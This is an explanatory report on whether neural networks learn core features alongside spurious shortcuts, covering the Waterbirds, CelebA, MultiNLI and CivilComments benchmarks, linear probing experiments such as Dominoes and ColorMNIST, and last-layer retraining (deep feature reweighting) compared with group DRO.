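# Whether neural networks learn core features alongside the spurious ones they rely on

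## Core features, spurious features and two ways a classifier can fail

A neural network that classifies pictures or text often learns to rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Bell and Wang (2024) retell the standard example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Photographers mostly find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a network trained on ordinary photographs tends to label a cow on yellow ground a camel. Researchers call the pasture a spurious feature, or shortcut, and the animal the core feature. The network does well on new photographs of the same sort but fails when cows appear outside pastures.

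The failure doesn't show what the network has learned about cows. The network may have no usable information about the animal, or it may have plenty that the background outweighs. The answer on a given picture is wrong in the same way in both cases, but the fix is different.

### Representation, last layer and average loss

A typical neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (activations) into another. The list that reaches the final layer is called the representation. In ResNet-50, an image network common in experiments on this question, it has 2,048 entries. The final layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of those entries for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) writes the classifier as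 m = h ∘ e, where the extractor e maps an input to its representation and the head h maps the representation to a class. Because the head only computes weighted sums, any recognition of beaks or waves has to happen in the extractor.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input, such as the species of a bird. A feature is decodable when a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the network's frozen activations, can predict it.

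Standard training adjusts all the weights, in the head and below it, to make one number small, the average loss over the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label yᵢ of input xᵢ a low probability. Minimizing the average loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The average counts every example equally, so a kind of picture that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight.

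According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a classifier can use a shortcut to classify most training examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out, leaving little training signal to push the network towards the core feature. The network then overfits to the few examples on which the shortcut fails. On this account, the fading signal might keep the network from forming the core feature, or it might only keep the head from giving that feature more weight.

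### What makes a feature spurious

The word "spurious" has no settled meaning in this field. Izmailov and colleagues use a causal definition: a feature is spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead counts a feature as core if it is part of the object's definition. A dog's limbs are therefore core, while a vase or food that tends to appear in the same picture is spurious. The paper also gives a formal definition but describes it as incomplete, because real data may contain other confounding factors.

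In practice, few researchers apply any formal test. Bell and Wang searched the literature, read 65 papers closely, and found very few that relied on causal theory. Most researchers instead judged a correlation by what it does, and Bell and Wang group these judgments into four kinds: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. These standards often agree. For example, one network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient, a correlation that fails all four. But the standards can also disagree. Brightness at night predicts the tidal range quite dependably because the moon affects both, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious even though it is useful for forecasting tides.

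Some definitions are harder to use here. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines a proposal that counts any single input feature as spurious if it carries information about the label. The word "terrible" in a film review would then be spurious. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a correlated feature becomes spurious only when the classifier picks it up. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, likewise define a shortcut relative to a particular model and a rival feature. They prove that any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to the core feature, which makes nearly every error a case of shortcut learning. Definitions that depend on the model are also awkward for studying what a network does with a feature, because whether the feature is spurious should not depend on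 what the study finds.

A version that avoids this defines both features by the data alone. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) supplies the first half: the core features determine the label through a fixed function. Write c for the core feature, s for the spurious one and y for the label. Then

- y = f(c), in the training data and in whatever data the classifier meets later;
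- P(y | s) ≠ P(y) in the training data, while in later data the link between s and y may weaken, vanish or reverse.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state a different condition. During training, s carries information about y that c lacks, but during deployment it carries none beyond c. This can hold only if c does not fully determine y. In a bird photograph the bird determines the label, so the condition fails if c is the bird itself, but it can hold if c is a network's imperfect representation of the bird, which is closer to what the last layer receives.

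### Waterbirds and the other benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets in which researchers know the shortcut in advance. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of them, Waterbirds. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto either a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, but in the test set each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

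| Training images | On water | On land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

(These counts follow the labelled table in Izmailov and colleagues, and Sagawa and colleagues also give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print the same four numbers against a different order of groups, which would make landbirds on water the rarest.)

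A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. The minority groups are the two in which the background suggests the wrong label. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right but every image in the minority groups wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups.

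Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, pretrained on the large image collection ImageNet, on Waterbirds. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, weighting groups by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified essentially every training image correctly in every group, so it had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Both figures are close to what a classifier using only the background would get.

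Baseline accuracy depends on the training recipe. For ERM on Waterbirds, again with a pretrained ResNet-50, Izmailov and colleagues report 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. A method that claims a ten-point gain should therefore be compared with the baseline in the same paper.

Three other datasets recur:

- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into blond and not blond; gender is the shortcut, since 94% of the blond people are women and only 1,387 images show blond men.
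- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither; words such as "never" and "nothing" are the shortcut, because about three quarters of the pairs with such a word are contradictions.
- CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women, Muslims or gay people.

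Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained with ERM reached 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The shortcut in CivilComments is weaker. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues use, about 16% of the comments that mention one of the listed identities are toxic, against 8% of the others. They record only whether a comment mentions any of these identities, which gives four groups when combined with the toxicity label. Kirichenko and colleagues keep eight identities separate and report the lowest accuracy among sixteen overlapping groups, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

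The groups also cover only the shortcuts that someone has labeled. *DDB* (2025) names hair length as another attribute that may correlate with blondness in CelebA, but the standard groups don't include it.

### A classifier with two features

The difference between the two diagnoses is easiest to see in a representation with only two entries. Let z_c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let z_s be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The head computes the score w_c z_c + w_s z_s and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Suppose training produces the weights (w_c, w_s) = (1, 2), so the background counts twice as much as the bird.

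| Group | z_c | z_s | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (2, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1, wrong | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 1, wrong | −1.8 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.2 |

With weights (1, 2), the classifier gets both majority groups right and both minority groups wrong, just as a pure background rule would, even though the representation identifies the bird without error. Changing the head's weights to (2, 0.2) makes it classify every group correctly, with no change to the layers below. This is a failure of feature use, because the representation contains the core feature but the head gives it too little weight.

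Now suppose that z_c is noise, +1 or −1 at random whatever the bird. The head then cannot distinguish waterbirds on land from landbirds on land, since both have z_s = −1 and a random z_c. Any set of weights classifies the same share of both groups as waterbirds, so its accuracies on the two groups add up to 100% and the worse one can never exceed 50%. This is a failure of feature learning, in which the representation does not carry the core feature in usable form. The network might still hold information about the bird, but if no weighted sum can extract it, it is as useless to the last layer as noise.

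Real representations probably fall between these cases. Suppose z_c matches the bird in 80% of images and z_s matches it in 95%, with independent errors and equally common classes. The weights that minimize the average logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) are then the log-odds of the two readings, ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the background. The ratio is roughly one to two, as in the table. A head with these weights is right 95% of the time on data like the training data, but wrong on every minority image. Refitting the head on data in which background and bird are unrelated reduces the background weight to zero. Accuracy is then 80% in every group, so accuracy on the original mixture falls from 95% to 80%. Refitting corrects the failure of use, which raises accuracy on the minority groups from 0% to 80%, but no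 head can recover the remaining 20 points because they are a failure of learning.

### The diagnosis before 2022, and what depends on it

Before 2022, researchers mostly blamed the representation when a classifier relied on spurious features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave strong evidence for this view in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They placed a handwritten digit, zero or one, above a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half alone was enough to predict the label. Then they shuffled one half across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs barely changed it. They concluded that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature and remain invariant to all the complex ones.

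But the shuffling test measures only the network's output. A network with a perfect truck detector in its representation would get the same result as one without it if its head gave the detector a weight near zero. The experiment shows that the networks did not use the photograph, but not whether they had learned anything about it. The digit was also a perfect predictor in training, so there were no minority examples to push the networks toward using the photograph.

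Kirichenko and colleagues describe the prevailing view as being that the whole network needs careful training to avoid spurious features. They argue instead that the problem lies in the weights assigned to the features. The older view was never unanimous, and they cite work from 2016 in which core and spurious features were often distinguishable in a network's internal activations.

How much of the network needs repair depends on which failure occurred. If the network learned the core features but its head does not use them, last-layer retraining may be enough. This method freezes the representation and fits a new head on data not used in the first training. For a two-class task, the head of a ResNet-50 has about 4,000 of the network's more than 20 million weights. If the network did not learn the core features, the layers below the head have to change, through more minority examples, different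 pretraining, or a different objective. Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training image. With tuned settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%. Because group DRO retrains the head and the layers below it together, the gain does not show which was at fault. A similar ambiguity arises for trained agents, which may pursue the wrong goal competently (goal misgeneralization) or simply act incompetently (capability misgeneralization).

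*Complexity Matters* (2024) summarizes recent experiments as showing that standard training does learn the harder core feature, as long as the spurious correlation is not perfect. However, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) lists among the "tenuous assumptions" behind current repair methods the idea that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly in the last layer.

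## Experiments that remove the shortcut or read features out of the network

Shuffling half of each image, as Shah and colleagues did, shows which half determines a network's answers, but not whether the network also learned something about the other half. To test that, researchers can remove the shortcut from the image and see what the network does without it, or discard the head and fit a probe to the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues did both in 2022.

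### Waterbirds with the background removed

They made four training sets from the bird and background images used in Waterbirds. In the first, the background matched the bird in the usual 95% of images. They removed all the minority images from the second, which raised the match to 100%, and swapped backgrounds in the third until the match fell to 50%, so that the background carried no information about the bird. The fourth showed each bird on plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on each set, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested every network on both normal Waterbirds images and the test birds against grey.

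| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey images the groups differ only in the type of bird, so the right-hand column gives the lower of the two class accuracies.

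The network trained at 100% is the most informative case. Its training images included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy on normal images was 38.4%. When grey replaced the background, it classified at least 94% of each type of bird correctly, 1.5 points below the network trained on birds alone. A network that had learned only backgrounds could not exceed about 50% worst-group accuracy on these images, because the grey is the same for both types.

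A network may score a grey background as somewhat more like water than land. That adds roughly the same amount to every image's score, which can lower the accuracy on one class but cannot separate the two classes. High accuracy on grey backgrounds is therefore good evidence that the representation encodes the bird, while low accuracy would have been hard to interpret. The test does not show where the bird features came from, and ImageNet pretraining may have supplied some of them.

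The network in the bottom row of the table was trained on grey images, so it never saw a background that correlated with anything. Yet its worst-group accuracy on normal images was only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained at 95%, presumably because the unfamiliar backgrounds lowered its accuracy. The gap between the two columns is therefore not a clean measure of how much a network relies on the shortcut.

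Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background with the bird as the shortcut. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. At 100%, it was 36.1% and 92.7%. A network trained only on backgrounds reached 92.4% on backgrounds alone, so training with the shortcut caused no measurable loss of accuracy there. The bird misled these networks just as badly as the background had misled networks classifying birds, although researchers have often suggested that networks are biased towards backgrounds.

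Why does removing the background help so much? Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the class scores that a trained network gave to each full test image, to the bird alone and to the background alone. The scores roughly add up:

score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

Kirichenko and colleagues call this logit additivity (a logit is a class score before it is converted into a probability). In the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 2), deleting the background term likewise turns the wrong score of −1 for a waterbird on land into a correct 1. In the real network, the bird-alone scores tracked the full-image scores more closely than the background-alone scores did. They take the additivity to suggest that the network processes bird and background almost independently and combines them only in the last layer. The evidence is a set of scatter plots for one dataset, whose images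 were made by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes, so the scores may not add up as closely for ordinary photographs.

### Dominoes and ColorMNIST

The Dominoes experiments remove the doubt about pretraining, because the networks start from random weights. The top half of each image shows a handwritten zero or one from the digit collection MNIST and serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label. Kirichenko and colleagues used three versions of the bottom half: a handwritten seven or nine, a coat or a dress from the clothing collection Fashion-MNIST, and a car or a truck from the photograph collection CIFAR-10. The zero or one matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. In the test images, all four combinations of top and bottom were equally common.

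They trained a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on each version. At 100% correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, as Shah and colleagues had found. They also blacked out the top half of the images to remove the shortcut, but they did not fully trust this test. A blacked-out half may look more like a one than a zero, because a one has fewer white pixels, so a network that relies on the top half could assign every such image to the same class.

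They therefore froze the network and fitted a linear probe (a logistic regression) to its representations of held-out images in which all four groups were equally large. Because the digit on top had no relation to the label in those images, the probe could not score well by relying on it. At 95% and 99% correlation, the probe's worst-group accuracy came close to that of a network trained and tested on bottom halves alone, on all three datasets. The network's representation therefore contained the core feature even when only one training image in a hundred broke the correlation.

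At 100% correlation, the probe did well when the bottom half showed sevens and nines or clothing, and failed when it showed cars and trucks. The successes may not all reflect learning from the bottom halves, because a network that can tell zeros from ones has stroke and edge detectors that might help with other simple pictures. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer on complete images. It reached 92.5% on the sevens and nines, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%.

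The probes at 95% and 99% correlation beat this baseline on every dataset. At 100%, only the probe on sevens and nines did, scoring 99% against 92%. On clothing and on cars and trucks, the probe did about as well as the network that had never seen a bottom half, so its high score on clothing is not evidence that the network being probed learned anything about coats and dresses. Kirichenko and colleagues report the comparison in an appendix, but their main text counts clothing among the successes. With a perfect shortcut, I would count one clear success out of three, though the count is tentative because there are so few datasets.

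Their ColorMNIST experiment has the same structure but uses color as the shortcut. The task is to sort digits into five pairs (zero or one, two or three, and so on), and each pair usually appears in a particular color. They trained a small convolutional network and then refitted its last layer on images with random colors.

| Color matches digit pair in | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
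| Worst-group accuracy, ERM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy, new last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, the same network reached 94.5% accuracy. At 95% correlation, training a new last layer recovered all but three points, so nearly all of the loss came from failing to use features the network had learned. At 100% correlation, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. The remaining 17-point gap to 94.5% looks like a failure to learn the features. There is no untrained-network baseline for the 77.3%, so some of that accuracy may not come from training.

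### Earlier experiments that found missing features

Two papers from 2020 seem to support the opposite conclusion. Besides the image experiment, Shah and colleagues built synthetic data in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. Each input is a list of 50 numbers. In the simple coordinate, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so one cut separates them. In each of the other 49 coordinates, the two classes alternate in five strips, or slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough to predict the label perfectly.

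Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates at once did not affect it. The networks were able to learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy on the slabs alone. When they took a network that already classified the slabs perfectly and continued training it on data that included the simple coordinate, its dependence on the slabs fell considerably.

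Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Shah and colleagues tested only perfect correlation. That is true of the image data, but in another synthetic experiment the simple coordinate predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each slab coordinate (now with seven strips) predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone. They reached about 95% accuracy on test data, although the slabs would have allowed 100%, and none of 180 combinations of training settings got a network to use them. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had memorized most of the training examples that the simple coordinate got wrong.

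This is harder to reconcile with Dominoes, where a 95% shortcut did no such damage to the representation. One difference is that a minority image in Dominoes shows a clear digit of the wrong class, whereas the exceptions in the synthetic data lie close to zero, where the simple coordinate is uninformative. Training on the synthetic data might therefore be less likely to produce the harder feature, though neither paper tests this explanation. Another difference is that the shuffling test measures only outputs, so the slab features may have been present but unused.

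They did analyze the weights inside the network in one case, a network with a single hidden layer trained on one simple coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise. They proved that the weights on the simple coordinate grow to about √d times those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates and the ratio ignores logarithmic factors. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values. The proof keeps the output weights fixed, so the imbalance arises entirely in the hidden layer.

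Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on artificial pictures of objects varying in shape, texture and color. They then fitted linear probes on pictures in which the three properties were unrelated. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, color was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less decodable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly, texture was the less decodable of the two. In both cases, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

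They also trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. An easy feature could be computed from the first half of the list with a weighted sum. A harder one, in the second half, depended on whether two entries differed (the XOR function), which no weighted sum can compute. The harder feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but once the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one. The harder feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer and trained on eight times as many examples as the network, recovered little more. Individual entries from the unused half were still decodable at around 80%, so the network had kept information about the entries without computing the feature from them.

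### Why the results are compatible

| Experiment | Shortcut right in training | Harder feature right in training | Measured | Finding on the harder feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, digit above car or truck | 100% | 100% | output | unused |
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | 95% or 100% | 100% | output | unused |
| Hermann and Lampinen, shape, texture, color | 100% | 100% | probe | weakened, sometimes below the untrained level |
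| Hermann and Lampinen, ones and zeros | 50–100% | 90% | probe | decodable only when used |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | 95% or 99% | 100% | probe | decodable almost as well as possible |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | 100% | 100% | probe | above baseline for sevens and nines only |

Shah and colleagues used images of a digit placed above a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, Kirichenko and colleagues also found no usable car-or-truck feature in the network. But they did find a usable one when the digit predicted the label imperfectly, with the same images and a similar architecture.

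Hermann and Lampinen's clearest cases of suppression also come from two kinds of experiment. In one, both features predicted the label perfectly, so the favored feature never failed during training. In the other, the hard feature was wrong one time in ten and the network learned from only 256 examples. In their experiment closest to Dominoes at 95%, one visual property always determined the label and another matched it in 10% to 90% of images. At every level of match, the property that determined the label became more decodable than it had been before training.

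Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that cases of suppression can be constructed, but that networks do learn the core feature in many challenging practical scenarios. I think these experiments support the first claim better than the second, since the images of pasted birds and stacked digits are constructed too. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that the field relies on such images because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and the features are easier to specify in semi-synthetic data. The paper contributes a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer.

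### What a linear probe can show

Above-chance probe accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, because an untrained network preserves much of its input and a linear classifier can often decode features from it. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Color was perfectly decodable from both untrained architectures. It is more useful to compare the trained network with the same network before training or, as in Dominoes, with a network trained on the shortcut alone.

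The probe may also learn the task itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the problem for larger probes, where a high score may reflect the probe's own capacity more than the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check, which they developed for language models. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word, relabels the whole text accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. If "walk" is now always an adjective, linguistic knowledge is of no help, and the probe has to memorize. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

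selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

Low selectivity is not always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and got 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation cannot encode random labels. A representation that identifies each word makes any word-by-word labeling easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines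 but objects that the best model for such a control task is one that only memorizes. Memorizing a label for each word is not enough for real language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next.

More recent work uses a control designed to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a successful answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting how early a state comes. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is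 chance and 1 is perfect.

For shortcuts, the corresponding precaution is to remove the correlation from the probe's own training data, as both Kirichenko and colleagues and Hermann and Lampinen did. Otherwise a probe for the bird could score 95% by using the background. A similar failure occurred in pilot tests for *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026). Probes meant to detect the color of a particular node in a diagram became nearly perfect by using whatever color appeared in that patch of the image, without identifying the node. Adding diagrams that lacked the node, with "absent" as the correct answer, solved the problem.

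A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The Dominoes networks, for example, had a 99% probe score but 0% worst-group accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues followed their probes with interventions that corrupted the relevant activations, and found that the model's answers depended on only some of the properties they had decoded.

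A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because a more flexible probe may find the property it missed. This matters less for the representation just below the head, because the head is also linear. The Dominoes probe was fitted to that representation on balanced images, so it is already a replacement for the head.

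## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

The Dominoes probe could replace the network's head, so it could repair the model as well as diagnose it. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues turned it into a form of last-layer retraining called deep feature reweighting (DFR) and tested it on the standard benchmarks.

### The procedure

DFR starts from an ordinary network, trained with ERM on all the training data without group labels or rebalancing. The researcher then does the following:

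1. Discard the head and freeze the layers below it.
2. Run a held-out set of examples, with known labels and groups, through the network and store their representations. Rescale each entry to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty).
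5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights to get the new head.

For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, step 4 minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where zᵢ is the representation of example i, w and b are the weights and offset of the new head, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only λ needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads on half of the held-out set, chose the λ that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

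Equal groups remove the correlation between shortcut and label, as they did for the Dominoes probe.

The penalty matters because the balanced sets are small. On Waterbirds, DFR fits the 2,048 weights of the new head to about 500 images. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit every example exactly in many different ways, most of which would fail on new images. An ℓ1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the head drops entries that contribute little. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

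Averaging several fits makes up for some of the data that step 3 discards, since each draw includes different members of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% worst-group accuracy and an average of three reached 88.6%. Further fits added little.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried keeping all the held-out data and sampling the groups equally often, so that minority examples repeat. This wastes less data than step 3, but it reached only 67.7% on CelebA. The method also lacked the ℓ1 penalty and the averaging, but the penalty can't explain the gap, because DFR without it still reached 86.0%. The researchers attribute the smaller gap on Waterbirds (89.2% against 92.9%) to its held-out set already being fairly balanced.

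### Why reusing the training data works worse

DFR could also take its balanced subsets from the training data, which would avoid the need to collect a separate set. But an ERM network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. To do so, its lower layers may have adjusted to those 56 images individually, so that their representations resemble those of other waterbirds for reasons that don't carry over to new images. A head fitted to these representations would then put weight on entries that are less informative at test time.

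Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift between the representations used to fit the head and those it later receives. When they plotted Waterbirds representations along the two main directions of variation, minority training images fell in a different region from minority test images, while held-out minority images overlapped with the test images.

They also ran a variant in which the minority examples were new to the network when they fit the head. They trained a network with ERM on the training data without the minority groups, then fit the head on a balanced subset of the training data that included those groups.

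| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| New head, reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| New head, held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| ERM without minority groups | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Same network, new head fitted with minority groups | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

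The advantage of held-out data over reused training data is clearest on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the training data, even though the held-out set is about a sixth as large. Held-out data also produced a better last layer on MultiNLI, although the smallest group has 613 examples in the held-out set and 1,521 in the training set.

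The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker, although the plots come from that dataset. Reusing training data there gave only about 224 balanced images (56 from each of four groups), compared with about 500 held-out images, so the 2.7-point advantage of held-out data may come from the larger number of images. Kirichenko and colleagues write that the variant without minority groups beat reused data on all four datasets, but for Waterbirds they report 89.9% for that variant and 90.2% for reused data.

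The last two rows also bear on what networks learn. Removing the minority groups from CivilComments left only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that mention none. A network trained on these comments scored 8.4% on its worst group, but retraining only its last layer raised that to 66.5%. Training on a nearly perfect shortcut therefore left much of the relevant information in the network. The network may not have learned to recognize toxicity from the biased comments alone, because its underlying language model had been pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

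### Group DRO and the benchmark results

The main rival to DFR at the time was group DRO. Earlier researchers had proposed it for changes in the mix of labels or data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to shortcuts in large neural networks. In place of ERM's average loss, it minimizes the loss of the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in group g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Recomputing every group's loss at each step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group. When an example has a high loss, its group's weight rises by an exponential factor, and the algorithm rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The network's parameters then move to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to its group's weight. A rare group that the network already handles well therefore gets little extra weight.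 That differs from simply sampling all groups equally often, which did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

Group DRO by itself often fails on large networks. Once a network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero, which leaves the worst-group objective almost nothing to improve. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from both ERM and group DRO when they trained to convergence with standard settings. To do better, they had to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalizing large weights much more heavily than usual (10,000 times more on Waterbirds). With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, an adjustment that favors small groups by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss,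 where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, raised this to 90.5%. DFR avoids the problem of perfectly fitted minority examples by using examples that the network has not fitted.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with published group DRO results. Sagawa and colleagues did not test CivilComments, so the group DRO figures for that dataset come from later work. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

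| Dataset | ERM, worst / mean | DFR, worst / mean | Group DRO, worst / mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR does about as well as group DRO on CelebA and CivilComments, where the differences are smaller than the variation between DFR runs. It is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and three points behind on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gap may come partly from the layers below the head, but it could also come from the way DFR fits the head.

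The repair costs mean accuracy: 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. Some loss is to be expected, because the shortcut really does help on data distributed like the training set. (One of the paper's ablation tables gives DFR's mean accuracy on CelebA as 89.6% instead of 91.3%, which would make the loss there 5.7 points.)

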